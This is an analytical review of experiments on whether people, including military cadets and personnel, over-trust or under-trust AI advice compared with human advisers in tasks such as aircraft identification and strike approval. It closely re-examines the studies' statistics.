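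This is a little circular, since people naturally prefer the adviser they think is better, but it does suggest that they have no fixed attitude to machines. An officer might welcome an algorithm that identifies aircraft and reject one that assesses whether a particular foreign leader is bluffing, even if the second is more accurate than her staff.

Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) analysed 440 results from 76,142 participants in consumer research and found a small average aversion to AI (−0.21 standard deviations). At that size, a randomly chosen rating of a human would be higher than a randomly chosen rating of an AI about 56 per cent of the time. They argue that this aversion depends heavily on context, is changing quickly and often comes from the way researchers study it. Both meta-analyses measure preference, not whether people follow machines more than they should.

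### What may be specific to machines

People expect different things from machines than from human advisers. Some believe that machines hardly ever make mistakes, a belief that automation researchers call the "perfect automation schema." Someone who believes this will rely heavily on a machine at first and be shocked when it fails.

An invented example shows how this could make her harsher on a machine even if she has nothing against machines. Suppose an officer believes that a system either works properly and is right 99 per cent of the time, or has a hidden fault and is right 60 per cent of the time. She gives it a 90 per cent chance of working properly, so she expects it to be right about 95 per cent of the time. Then it misidentifies an aircraft. The chance that it works properly falls to

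(0.9 × 0.01) / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.4) ≈ 0.18

and she now expects it to be right only 67 per cent of the time. She also has a human analyst, and she thinks he is equally likely to be the kind who is right 85 per cent of the time or the kind who is right 75 per cent of the time. If he makes the same mistake, her estimate of his accuracy falls from 80 to 79 per cent.

She preferred the system before the error and prefers the analyst after it, and she reasoned correctly from her beliefs both times. If the system is right 90 per cent of the time, she was wrong to think it must be either nearly perfect or broken. So a sharp loss of trust after one error can be rational and still leave her with the worse adviser.

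The experiments by Jones and colleagues are only weak evidence for such expectations. Students did rely heavily on the language model from the start, and their trust fell with bad experience but did not grow with good experience. But the instructions in the first two experiments called the model "an advisor" without saying it was an AI, and warned that it might be wrong. Some students may have thought the advisor was a person and trusted it because it wrote well.

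Machines can also seem objective because they have no career to protect and no favourite theory. Castelo and colleagues found that people trust algorithms more when the task itself seems objective. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) notes that people often have more confidence in an algorithm's recommendation even though they have little idea how it works. That confidence can be misplaced, because an algorithm trained on biased records will repeat the bias even without a motive.

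An officer can ask an analyst why he thinks an aircraft is hostile, but she can't get an explanation from a coloured box. Language models can answer such questions, though their answers may not describe how they reached their recommendations. Participants in the donation study asked the AI more factual and ethical questions than they asked human advisers. But conversation did not help students work out why an adviser kept being wrong. Jones and colleagues asked those who had talked to the always-wrong model whether it had made honest errors or had been told to mislead them. The students rated the two explanations almost equally likely (5.7 and 5.9 out of 7), though the second was true.

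Nobody can demote a machine or put it on trial. This might make an officer more careful, because she alone must answer for the decision, or less careful, because she can blame the system. There is little evidence for either effect on reliance. Maier and colleagues cite an experiment in which whether advice came from an AI or a human affected how responsible people seemed for selfish behaviour, but not how much others would pay to punish them.

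### Saved effort and "cognitive surrender"

A machine's answer also saves people the trouble of thinking. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) call adopting an AI's answer with little or no scrutiny "cognitive surrender". They distinguish it from deliberately handing over part of a task, as when someone uses a calculator.

Participants answered seven questions from a test in which the obvious answer is wrong. In the best-known question of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but most people think of ten. In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult an AI assistant. The researchers set the assistant to give the right answer on some questions and the obvious wrong answer on others, with a short explanation each time.

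People consulted the assistant on a little over half of the questions. On those questions, they followed its advice 92.7 per cent of the time when it was right and 79.8 per cent when it was wrong.

The second figure overstates the assistant's influence, because Shaw and Nave didn't record people's answers before they consulted it, and many people would have given the assistant's wrong answer anyway. The effect on accuracy is a better measure. People answered 45.8 per cent of questions correctly on their own, 71.0 per cent when the available assistant was right and 31.5 per cent when it was wrong. If the assistant made a difference only when people consulted it, wrong advice led to about 27 fewer correct answers per 100 consultations, and right advice led to about 46 more. The loss from wrong advice is still serious, and people could have checked the answers with simple arithmetic.

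The assistant also made people more confident. Those who had access to it reported 77 per cent confidence in their answers, compared with 65 per cent for those who worked alone, although about half of the assistant's answers were wrong. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that wrong advice made people less willing to admit ignorance, even when they were paid to be accurate. The AI in that study was almost always wrong, however, so the effect may be different with a system that is usually right.

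In a second experiment, Shaw and Nave gave some people 30 seconds per question. The time limit did not make people follow the assistant more often. They followed its wrong answers about as often with the limit (72.3 per cent) as without it (74.6 per cent), and its right answers less often (67.4 per cent, compared with 80.3), so under the limit they were no more likely to follow right advice than wrong advice. However, the drop for right advice was not clearly larger than the small drop for wrong advice. When people had to answer without the assistant, the limit clearly reduced their accuracy, from 46.9 to 32.6 per cent.

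The third experiment paid people for correct answers and told them after each question whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3 per cent of the wrong advice, while a comparison group rejected 20.0 per cent. They also followed right advice slightly more often (92.2 per cent against 87.6). Dietvorst's participants had reacted to visible errors by avoiding the algorithm, but these people became better at telling when to follow the advice. They could inspect each answer and its explanation separately, which is much harder with a forecast of a student's performance. Because payment and feedback came together, the experiment can't show which helped.

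The three experiments show that people followed wrong advice from an AI too often, but none included a human adviser, so they don't show whether people would have followed a person's wrong advice less often. People may copy a classmate's answer just as readily to avoid a tedious sum, and a busy commander may approve a trusted officer's plan without reading it. To test whether surrender is specific to machines, an experiment would have to give people the same wrong answers, with the same explanations and at the same speed, but attribute them to a human.

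## Do people treat an AI and a human analyst differently when identifying targets?

People treat the two slightly differently, but the direction of the difference varies. Two studies used the same aircraft task, one with the public in nine countries and one with cadets at West Point. In both, people followed an "AI algorithm" about as readily as a "human analyst". The cadets followed wrong AI advice much less often than civilians their age, but the reason for this is less certain.

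### The aircraft task

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave the task to 9,000 adults in nine countries, about 1,000 in each. Polling firms ran the survey in 2022 with representative samples in the United States, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom, and with urban adults in China and Russia.

Participants first practised on five aircraft, with no time limit and with feedback after each answer. They then judged ten more, five easier and five harder, with 10 or 7 seconds for each. In the easier rounds, the aircraft's distinguishing features were partly obscured, but a careful person could still work out the answer. In the hardest rounds, one feature was missing, so nobody could be sure.

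After each first answer, participants received advice from a "team member", either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. They read that this adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" for the task or was still going through it. The wording was otherwise identical. Participants then saw a reminder of their first answer and chose a final one. In about one in nine rounds, they read instead that their team could not reach them, and their first answer stood.

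The computer also decided at random whether the advice was right, with equal odds, so every adviser was right about half the time, however well tested it was supposed to be. With only two possible answers, this was no better than guessing. The comparison between the AI and the human is fair because their advice was equally good. But participants had no way of knowing how poor the advice was, which complicates any claim that they trusted it too much or too little.

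### The public's uneven preference

The 9,000 adults changed 23 per cent of their answers after receiving advice. They switched more often after advice from the human analyst than from the AI when a line on the screen described the adviser as well tested, but more often after advice from the AI when the line described the adviser as still in testing.

Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people hold humans and machines to different standards. People have the most confidence in a fully trained human, but they may think that even an unfinished algorithm makes fewer mistakes than a half-trained person. The same words may also mean different things when applied to an algorithm and an analyst, because developers often release software while they are still testing it, whereas an analyst who is "being trained" sounds like a beginner. To separate these explanations, the researchers would have had to ask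 how accurate people expected each adviser to be.

The study's estimate that AI advice raised switching by 4.5 percentage points could easily be mistaken for the difference between AI and human advice. It comes from a regression, a statistical model that estimates the influence of several factors at once, run on all 90,160 rounds. The model compares the AI rounds with all the others, including about 10,000 in which no advice arrived and nobody could switch. Even if people had followed the AI and the human equally often, the model would have produced a gap of about four points.

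Difficulty affected switching more than the description of the adviser did. People switched 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds when the advice came from an AI, and 4.1 points more often when it came from a human. Describing the adviser as well tested added only 1.7 points for the AI and 1.6 for the human. Relying on an adviser when your own view is poor makes sense if the adviser can see something you can't. In this task, however, the advice was random even in the hard rounds, so it gave people no extra information.

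People who were better at the task relied on the AI less. Those who had identified none of the five practice aircraft correctly changed over 25 per cent of their answers after AI advice, compared with 18 per cent for those who had identified all five. The best performers switched about 20 per cent of the time for a well-tested algorithm and 16 per cent for one still in testing. But people followed a well-tested human about 24 per cent of the time whatever their practice score. The best performers therefore preferred a well-tested human to a well-tested machine by about four percentage points, a preference the worst performers did not share.

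Information about testing had little effect on people who distrusted AI. People with above-average trust in AI changed substantially more answers when the algorithm was well tested than when it was still in testing. An armed force that publishes good test results for a system may therefore mostly persuade operators who already trust such systems. Horowitz and Kahn also conclude that people with warmer attitudes to AI follow its advice more, but the evidence is mixed. In their regressions that also account for knowledge of AI, the coefficient for positive sentiment is negative.

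### Does a little knowledge of AI make people rely on it too much?

The curve in the study's title relates people's background in AI to how often they followed AI advice. Horowitz and Kahn measured that background with an index from 0 to 1, which combined answers to two quiz questions, familiarity with AI through news, friends or work, and experience with programming and AI applications. According to their model, people at the bottom of the index switched 20 per cent of the time after AI advice. The rate rose to a peak of 25 per cent and then fell to 16 per cent at the top. The curve was steepest for familiarity, where the rate rose from 19 to 29 per cent and then fell to 22.

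The researchers compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know. On this account, complete novices are wary of AI, people with some knowledge know what it can do but not where it fails, and people with a lot of knowledge know both.

The curve does not establish this, though it may be true. It shows how often people changed their answers after AI advice, whether the advice was right or wrong. People with middling knowledge relied on the AI more than others did, but not necessarily more than its accuracy warranted. The curve also leaves out the rounds with human advice, so these people may have been more willing to follow advice from any source. Only 25 of about 9,000 people answered both quiz questions correctly, so few had much expertise.

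A chart in the study's appendix provides better evidence. It covers cases where AI advice led people to change a wrong answer to a right one or a right answer to a wrong one. Among people who had done badly during practice and had little background in AI, only about half of these changes were improvements, so they gained almost nothing from the advice. Among those who had done badly during practice but had the most background in AI, nearly 70 per cent were improvements. This suggests that people who know more about AI are better at telling good advice from bad, although they may also be better educated or more attentive.

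### Cadets and civilians

Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment at West Point in May 2025. The director of a required international relations course invited 529 cadets, and 236 completed the survey for a tiny amount of course credit. The researchers compared these respondents with 702 people from the 2022 survey aged 25 or younger who had attended university.

The researchers had reasons to expect either result. Future officers might learn to hand decisions to machines because they are under pressure to decide quickly, especially if they don't understand the technology well. But West Point teaches all its cadets about military technology and AI, and they have a strong incentive to learn to use it properly because they may one day depend on it in combat. Either way, the researchers expected cadets to show less algorithm aversion than civilians.

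The cadets were enthusiastic about AI but doubted its accuracy. Net agreement (the percentage who agreed minus the percentage who disagreed) with the statement that AI is, on balance, more accurate than humans was +26.6 among the young civilians and −6.9 among the cadets. Despite their general doubts about AI, the cadets followed its advice as often as human advice.

| Share of answers changed, as reported | Cadets | Young civilians |
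|---|---|---|
| After advice from an AI algorithm | 6.5% | 12.1% |
| After advice from a human analyst | 6.1% | 11.1% |
| After advice from a well-tested adviser | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| After advice from an adviser still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |

In both groups, the difference between AI and human advice could be due to chance. The cadets switched nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, while the young civilians switched almost equally often for both.

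All of these rates are probably about half what they should be. For the same measure, the paper's summary tables give an overall rate of 14 per cent for cadets and 23 per cent for young civilians. An overall rate can't be higher than the rates for both AI and human advice, and neither the paper nor its supplement explains the discrepancy. Someone probably divided the changes made after each kind of advice by all the rounds with advice, instead of only the rounds with that kind. The two rates would then add up to the overall rate, as the civilians' do (12.1 and 11.1 make 23.2). The cadets' rates add up to 12.6, which is only roughly 14, so this explanation isn't certain. If it is right, the cadets changed about 13 per cent of their answers after AI advice and 12 per cent after human advice, and the civilians about 24 and 22 per cent. The conclusion about the source effect would stay the same,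 because the mistake would affect the rates for both advisers equally.

Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' attention to testing as a sign of "justified confidence", meaning that their expectations of a system match its accuracy. Paying attention to testing was sensible, since a well-tested adviser is normally better than an untested one. But in this experiment the well-tested advisers were right no more often than the others, so the result doesn't show that the cadets' reliance matched the accuracy of the advice.

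### Which error is more common?

The researchers then counted errors in the easier rounds with AI advice, where participants could have checked the answer themselves. Cadets followed wrong advice in 20 of 516 rounds (3.9 per cent) and young civilians in 143 of 1,592 (9.0 per cent). Cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 per cent of rounds and civilians in 45.1 per cent. The researchers concluded that both groups were much more likely to reject correct advice than to accept wrong advice, and that whatever protected the cadets from automation bias had not made them more willing to take correct advice.

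The figures for rejecting right advice are almost certainly too high. The paper says that the analysis selected rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but there are too many rounds for that. Each participant had five easier rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions involved AI advice. The expected number of easier rounds with AI advice is therefore

cadets: 236 × 5 × 4/9 ≈ 524

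young civilians: 702 × 5 × 4/9 = 1,560

These figures are very close to the 516 and 1,592 rounds in the analysis. Because the advice was random, it would have contradicted the first answer only about half the time, so counting only disagreements would have given about half as many rounds. The researchers therefore seem to have included every easier round with AI advice, whether or not the AI disagreed with the participant.

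The researchers counted participants as following advice only if they switched their answers. A cadet who was already right and kept her answer when the AI agreed with her would therefore count as averse to algorithms.

This seems to have happened often. If the AI was right in half of the rounds, it gave the cadets correct advice about 258 times. The researchers recorded 229 cases of algorithm aversion, which is 89 per cent of that total. For the civilians the figure is 90 per cent. If all 229 were real rejections, the cadets' first answers must have been wrong in almost nine out of ten of the easier rounds with correct advice, but they were right 77 per cent of the time.

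The practice scores give a rough idea of how many rejections were possible, since right advice can only correct a wrong first answer.

| Easier rounds with AI advice | Cadets | Young civilians |
|---|---|---|
| All rounds | 516 | 1,592 |
| Rounds with right advice (estimated) | 258 | 796 |
| Rounds recorded as "algorithm aversion" | 229 | 718 |
| Wrong answers in practice | 23% | 48% |
| Rounds in which right advice contradicted a wrong first answer (estimated) | 59 | 382 |

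So the cadets could have rejected a needed correction about 59 times, not 229. If the advice was right 258 times and the researchers recorded 229 rejections, the cadets switched to the right answer in the other 29 rounds. Subtracting those from the 59 leaves about 30 real rejections, compared with 20 cases in which they followed wrong advice. The same calculation for the civilians gives about 304 real rejections and 143 cases of following wrong advice.

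Rejecting right advice was therefore probably the more common error among civilians, though by much less than the published figures suggest. Among cadets, the two errors are too close to tell which was more common. The estimate of 30 rejections for the cadets assumes that the AI was right 258 times. It falls to about 23 if the AI was right 268 times and rises to about 38 if the AI was right 248 times.

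The two groups also no longer look similar. On these estimates, cadets rejected a needed correction in about 6 per cent of all the easier rounds with AI advice, and civilians in about 19 per cent. This would support the prediction that cadets would show less algorithm aversion, which the researchers thought their data had contradicted. The estimate for cadets may be too low, because they practised without a time limit and probably made more mistakes under pressure. If only 65 per cent of their first answers were right, they rejected needed corrections in about 12 per cent of these rounds, still below the civilian figure.

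The same way of counting understates how often automation bias occurred. The rates of 3.9 and 9.0 per cent include rounds in which the advice was right, so nobody could have followed wrong advice. When Kahn and colleagues looked only at rounds with wrong AI advice and adjusted for differences between the groups, their model gave rates of 8.3 per cent for cadets (uncertainty range 4.4 to 12.1) and 18.2 per cent for civilians (15.0 to 21.3). The ranges do not overlap. Dividing the 20 and 143 errors by half of all the rounds gives similar rates, which supports the reading of the counts given above.

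Even these rates include people whose first answer was the same wrong answer the AI gave, so they could not switch to it. If these people are excluded, again using the practice scores, cadets followed wrong advice in about 10 per cent of the remaining cases and civilians in about 35 per cent. The cadets' advantage is larger on this measure because more of their first answers were right.

The cadets' remaining rejections are also hard to call algorithm aversion, because the experiment gives no grounds for saying that the cadets under-trusted the AI they were given. It was right only half the time, and the cadets did better than that in practice. When right and wrong advice are equally common, the advice is right in a disagreement exactly as often as the person's first answer is wrong. For someone as accurate as the average cadet in practice, that is 23 per cent of disagreements, so she would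 have done best to ignore the AI unless a second look changed her mind. For the average civilian it is 48 per cent, so following the AI or ignoring it made little difference. Neither the cadets nor the civilians could have known this, and anyone who believed that the algorithm had been extensively tested had some reason to defer to it.

### Does training explain the cadets' results?

Kahn and colleagues think West Point's military training and AI education probably helped the cadets resist wrong advice, though they say they can't prove it. The headline of Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) goes further, but the researchers did not train anyone. They compared cadets, who had chosen a military academy and been admitted to it, with people who had answered an online survey three years earlier. The article also describes the errors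 as trusting "a mistaken chatbot", but the advice was a single sentence identifying the aircraft as friendly or hostile.

The simplest alternative explanation is that the cadets were better at identifying aircraft. The young civilians got only 52 per cent of the practice rounds right, about what they would have got by guessing, although they had no time limit and received feedback. Some may not have understood the task or may not have been paying attention. People who are guessing have no reason to keep their first answer, and those clicking at random will often switch. After the researchers adjusted for practice scores, the cadets' odds of following wrong advice were still about 60 per cent lower. But a score out of five is a crude measure of skill and a worse one of effort, so the adjustment can't fully account for differences in either.

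Being at West Point predicted better performance, but general military training, selection or effort is at least as plausible an explanation for this as AI education. If AI education were the main reason, cadets and civilians who knew more about AI should also have followed wrong advice less often. The cadets did score higher on the index of AI background (0.41 compared with 0.25), but the index had no detectable relationship with following wrong advice in the model that compares the two groups. The model included only a straight-line relationship for the index, so it could have missed a curve like the one in the larger survey.

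Nationality could also explain some of the difference between cadets and civilians. All the cadets attended an American academy, while the civilians came from nine countries, and the model does not adjust for country. Comparing the cadets with American students of the same age would have been more informative, but the 2022 survey had only about 1,000 Americans of all ages, few of whom would have been students that age.

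Critics might also object to the three-year gap, during which ChatGPT appeared. Kahn and colleagues reply that identifying an aircraft from its shape requires no knowledge of technology, so the task was no easier in 2025. They also doubt that the average person's understanding of AI had changed much, especially outside the United States. The first argument is convincing, but the second is less so, because Kahn and colleagues also say that wider use of AI since 2022 undoubtedly explains some of the cadets' higher scores for AI knowledge and experience. That wider use could also have changed how the cadets responded to AI advice.

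A more serious problem is that Kahn and colleagues report how often each group followed wrong advice from the AI but not from the human analyst. If cadets resisted both equally well, their advantage has little to do with automation and may come from skill or a general reluctance to change their minds. Their overall switching rates were nearly the same for both advisers, which suggests this may be the case. The experiment collected the data needed to check, since the human analyst was also wrong half the time.

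Michael Horowitz, one of the researchers and a former Pentagon official, was more cautious than the headline. He told Defense One that the study suggested training to reduce automation bias "could be effective", and that the cadets' training was probably not typical of the military. In their 2024 report on automation bias, Kahn and colleagues had already recommended training, along with better design and procedures. The West Point results are consistent with that advice but do not test it. A proper test would give AI training to a randomly chosen half of a class, then give both halves right and wrong advice from an AI and from a human.

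Horowitz and Kahn had argued that the public could stand in for military personnel in the original survey because there was no reason to expect the two groups to perform an identification task differently. The cadets' results weaken that assumption. Cadets were better at the task than the public, changed fewer answers and paid more attention to how well tested the adviser was, so surveys of civilians may exaggerate how easily soldiers would follow a wrong identification. Cadets are also an imperfect substitute for experienced officers, and Kahn and colleagues call for similar experiments with non-commissioned officers, other services and people later in their careers.

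Neither group had much reason to worry about being wrong. The cadets received course credit for finishing the survey regardless of their answers, and calling an aircraft hostile did not lead to anyone firing at it.

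## What happens when the advice is to use lethal force?

Israeli military personnel were less willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from an AI system than when it came from human officers. But American cadets changed their minds about whom to sacrifice in a war as often when the adviser was a robot as when it was a human, and civilians often reversed a simulated decision about killing because a robot disagreed with them. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the experiments involved different decisions and gave people different amounts of information.

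### Fewer approvals when a machine proposes the strike

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Ryan Shandler, Yahli Shereshevsky and Michael Gross in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, comes closest to a real targeting officer's work. The researchers built a detailed replica of an AI decision-support system in use for military targeting. They then ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reprinted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026).

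Participants assessed target intelligence from either an AI or human analysts. In their project description, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, Shereshevsky, Gross and Shandler did not predict which source personnel would favor. Personnel might defer to an AI because it seems objective and efficient, or prefer human assessments because they worry about the AI's limits and about who is accountable for its mistakes.

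The second prediction was right. *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) reports that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from AI, especially when the expected collateral damage (harm to civilians and their property) was high. The gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information.

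Shereshevsky contrasts this result with a common assumption in law and ethics that people will defer to AI targeting recommendations until they do little more than rubber-stamp them. He points out that scholars often repeat this assumption without evidence and overlook research on people's reluctance to rely on machines when the stakes are high. He also warns that his result comes from a single study with clear limitations.

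He and his colleagues found no evidence of automation bias, but a preference for human sources can't rule it out. The experiments are good evidence against the idea that soldiers trust a machine more than a colleague. They are much weaker evidence against the idea that officers approve a machine's proposals without checking them, because an officer can do that with proposals from either source.

The result about detail fits Yaniv's explanation that people discount advice because they can't see the adviser's reasons. An officer who knows only that "the system" has nominated a house has to judge the system, but if she also sees the evidence for the nomination, she can judge that, and it matters less who collected it. The abstract describes the effect as a reduction in algorithm aversion, which suggests that approvals of the machine's strikes rose. According to the abstract, the explanations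 also led to more thoughtful evaluation. But equal approval rates don't show that participants became better at telling good targets from bad, since a list of suspicious signs can also make a wrong target look convincing.

### Under-trust or sound caution?

Approval rates alone can't show whether participants trusted the machine too little, since that depends on how accurate its advice was.

The effect of collateral damage is also harder to interpret than it looks. It might seem to show that people trust machines less as the stakes rise. But the same pattern would appear if their trust stayed constant and the strike simply had to clear a higher bar. Suppose an officer values the destruction of a real target at *V* and counts the collateral damage as a cost *C*, which she incurs whether or not the target is real. Hitting a wrong target costs a further *W*. If *p* is the chance that the target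 is real, the strike is worth approving when

*pV* > *C* + (1 − *p*)*W*

or, rearranged,

*p* > (*C* + *W*) / (*V* + *W*)

Let *V* and *W* both be 10. When the collateral damage is 2, the target must be at least 60 per cent likely to be real. When it is 7, the target must be at least 85 per cent likely. Now suppose the officer believes that human analysts are right about 90 per cent of targets and the system about 80 per cent. At low collateral damage, she approves strikes from both. At high collateral damage, she approves only the analysts', although her opinion of the machine is exactly what it was before. (The law of armed conflict forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the military advantage, and no sum like this can settle what is excessive.)

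Whether she is making a mistake depends on how accurate the system and the analysts are, which she may not know. If the system is right 90 per cent of the time, she trusts it too little and rejects strikes that meet her own standard. If it is right 80 per cent of the time, her caution is sound. If the analysts are also right only 80 per cent of the time, she trusts them too much, and persuading her to treat the system like the analysts would lead her to approve more strikes that fall short of her standard.

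Until an armed force has measured how often an AI system is right, it seems better to err toward rejecting its proposals for strikes with high expected collateral damage. A commander can't undo a strike on the wrong house, but she can usually return to a target she passed over, though people on her own side sometimes die because of the delay. The same reasoning supports demanding more evidence from any source whose accuracy hasn't been measured, which includes most human analysts.

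Press reports seem to conflict with the experiments. A reader of Schneier's post objected that Israeli operators in Gaza had reportedly approved suggestions from Lavender, the system that scores people as possible threats, in as little as 20 seconds. The reader also wondered whether personnel behave differently when they know researchers are watching, which is possible. But the reports and the experiments could also both be accurate, since an officer with a long queue of targets and an order to work through it may approve proposals that she would question in a study.

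Officers who are more cautious about each strike may still authorise more strikes overall. Shereshevsky imagines human analysts who find a hundred lawful targets in a year and an AI system that generates fifty a day. If officers approved 90 per cent of the analysts' targets but only half of the system's, they would authorise 90 strikes from the analysts' list and more than 9,000 from the system's. His own concern is that armed forces have often held back from attacking lawful targets partly because they could not attack them all, and that these systems remove that limit.

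### When the adviser's reliability is on the screen

*Confiance et biais d'automatisation* (Marchand, Maille and colleagues, 2024) reports a French experiment on close air support, in which aircraft attack ground targets near friendly troops. A soldier called a joint terminal attack controller normally guides the crew to the target. The experiment had the controller compete with an autonomous AI drone, and it gave participants the information an officer would need to choose between the two.

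The participants were 37 student pilots and 37 operational pilots and navigators from fighter squadrons, all men. In each of 64 rounds, the controller and the drone each sent an image of a different place, and both images fitted the target's description. Participants had five seconds to choose one. The screen showed a reliability of 20, 50, 70 or 90 per cent for each adviser, and each participant saw every combination four times.

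| Stated reliability | Students chose the controller | Operational crews chose the controller |
|---|---|---|
| Controller more reliable | 76% | 89% |
| Both equally reliable | 60% | 71% |
| Drone more reliable | 37% | 28% |

Both groups usually chose the more reliable adviser, but they did so more consistently when that adviser was human. When the advisers were equally reliable, the operational crews clearly favoured the human controller. The students' 60 per cent preference for the controller could be due to chance, and so could the difference between the two groups. The researchers had expected the older, more experienced crews to prefer the AI.

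The preference at equal reliability is a pure source effect, and it cost nothing, since either image was as likely to be right. It became costly when the drone was more reliable. If exactly one image is right and the two advisers make their mistakes independently, the chance that it is the drone's is

*d*(1 − *h*) / (*d*(1 − *h*) + *h*(1 − *d*))

where *d* is the drone's reliability and *h* the human controller's. For a drone at 90 per cent and a controller at 70 per cent, this comes to 0.79. Averaged over the six pairings in which the drone was ahead, it is nearly 85 per cent. The operational crews nevertheless chose the controller in 28 per cent of those rounds, whereas they chose the drone in only 11 per cent of the rounds in which the controller was ahead by the same margins. Taken at face value, the stated figures make this under-trust of the machine.

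The crews had some reason not to take the percentages at face value. They had flown real close air support missions and knew what a controller on the ground can do, while the experiment placed the drone in a future air combat system. A percentage is weak evidence compared with years of working with ground controllers. Participants also never learned which image was right, so they couldn't check the percentages.

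Marchand and colleagues conclude that automation bias was absent, by which they mean that participants did not favour the automated adviser over the human one. The experiment could not show whether pilots would follow the drone when its advice contradicted what they saw, because the researchers had chosen images that were equally plausible. It also could not separate age from experience, since the oldest student was 28 and the youngest operational crew member was 29.

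The researchers suggest that the high risk of the mission may have turned people against the machine, but they did not vary the risk. Earlier experiments that did vary it had conflicting results. According to the researchers' review, Lyons and Stokes found that people at an air base chose the automated adviser more often as the risk increased, while Pearson and colleagues found no significant difference between the advisers among university students.

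### Changing one's mind because the adviser disagrees

In the Israeli and French studies, participants judged what someone else had proposed. In *Over-trust in AI recommendations about whether or not to kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), civilians first made their own simulated decisions about whether to kill, and a robot then agreed or disagreed. When it disagreed, they often reversed their decision, although its advice was random.

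Random advice deserves no weight, so the title's claim of over-trust is justified. Suppose a person's first decision is right 70 per cent of the time. Because the robot's advice is random, her first decision is also right in 70 per cent of the cases where the robot disagrees. If she reverses half of those decisions, she is right in only 50 per cent of those cases, the same as tossing a coin. She may have had sensible grounds for reversing if she couldn't discover that the advice was random, but she would still have killed the wrong people.

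Without a human adviser for comparison, we can't tell how many of the reversals happened because the adviser was a robot. People who are unsure of a decision may drop it when anyone disagrees. If a human giving the same random advice had caused just as many reversals, the danger would be second opinions in general, and replacing the robot with a person would not help. If the human had caused more, the result would fit the preference for human sources in *Black Box Warfare*, even though the participants over-trusted the robot. It would also help to know how many people change their decision when simply asked to think again.

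*Robots in the moral loop* (2025), which cites Holbrook and colleagues as evidence that artificial agents can sway people, does include a human adviser. For three months, 62 US military cadets worked on command-and-control exercises with an assistant that gathered intelligence, checked targets and analysed threats. The researchers randomly assigned 41 cadets to a humanoid robot and 21 to a person in the same role.

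The cadets then faced an imaginary war in which they had to trade soldiers' lives against civilians'. They had five options: sacrifice all the soldiers and save all the civilians, do the reverse, or choose one of three compromises in between. After their first choice, the assistant advised them in writing to minimise total deaths, which in this dilemma meant sacrificing the civilians. The researchers call this advice utilitarian, after the view that the best choice is the one with the best overall outcome.

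Thirty cadets changed their answer, nearly all of them towards the advice. They were 20 of the 41 advised by a robot (49 per cent) and 10 of the 21 advised by a human (48 per cent). The groups were small, and the margin of error around the difference is about 26 percentage points in either direction, so even a large preference for one adviser could have gone unnoticed.

The assistant then recommended the opposite, minimising civilian deaths. Of the 30 cadets who had changed their answer, 28 changed it again, and six other cadets changed theirs for the first time. All 34 moved towards protecting civilians.

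The researchers call this a "moral rebound", in which people return to their own values after a machine has led them away. Sixteen of the 30 did return to exactly their first answer. The researchers describe the other 14 as having integrated the advice into a lasting change. This is misleading, because their other counts imply that 13 of the 14 ended up more protective of civilians than they had been at the start, which is the direction of the second piece of advice rather than the first. A simpler explanation is that these cadets followed the assistant's most recent advice. Everyone received the advice in the same order, and no group answered three times without advice, so the experiment can't settle which explanation is better.

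The cadets' comments were a poor guide to their behaviour. One in the robot group wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer," and others complained that a program sees only the end goal. Cadets with a human adviser objected to the person instead ("He's an idiot"). Yet the robot group changed their decisions just as often as the human-adviser group. In each group, no more than 8 per cent of the explanations said that the cadet was simply following the adviser.

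The dilemma had no agreed right answer, so the experiment cannot show over-trust the way an experiment with random advice can. But the assistant supplied no new facts either time, so many of the cadets changed their judgment about who should die, and then changed it back, because of a recommendation alone. The millions of deaths were imaginary, and an officer considering a real strike would probably hold her view more firmly.

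### When soldiers can see for themselves

Australian trainee officers, by contrast, appear to have ignored an AI almost completely. Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues note in *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* that the Australian Defence Force is already introducing teams of humans and machines. One product for such teams draws a box around each object in a camera feed and names it.

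*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* (Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues) tested imitations of these labels on 81 trainees, mostly in their third year at the Australian Defence Force Academy. Each trainee played a gunner using a remote weapon to cover colleagues on a reconnaissance mission. In each of 12 clips, about 20 seconds long, a stranger approached with a weapon or a harmless object such as a camera or phone. The trainee could shoot by clicking the mouse, but the orders allowed this only after the trainee had positively identified hostile intent. The labels were correct in some clips, incorrect in others and absent from the rest.

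The labels made no statistically significant difference to whether the trainees decided correctly. In one series of clips, the trainees needed help, because they did much worse when the stranger carried a camera than when he carried a rifle. If the researchers' estimates come from an ordinary logit model (the usual statistical model for yes-or-no choices), they imply that even in the clearer footage, trainees decided correctly about 93 per cent of the time for the rifle but only 29 per cent for the camera, so they would have shot a person with a camera about seven times in ten. Correct labels did not noticeably reduce this. In the other series, the trainees were right about 95 per cent of the time in clear footage, so good labels had little room to improve their results.

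Dobos and colleagues take the result as a sign that soldiers may rely on AI too little, and suggest that people may trust their own senses over a system whose workings they can't see. But half the labels were wrong, and the researchers warned the trainees that labels could be wrong. Such labels deserve little weight, as with the advice in the aircraft experiments. An ideal gunner might have used a label as a reason to look again, but not as a reason to shoot or hold fire.

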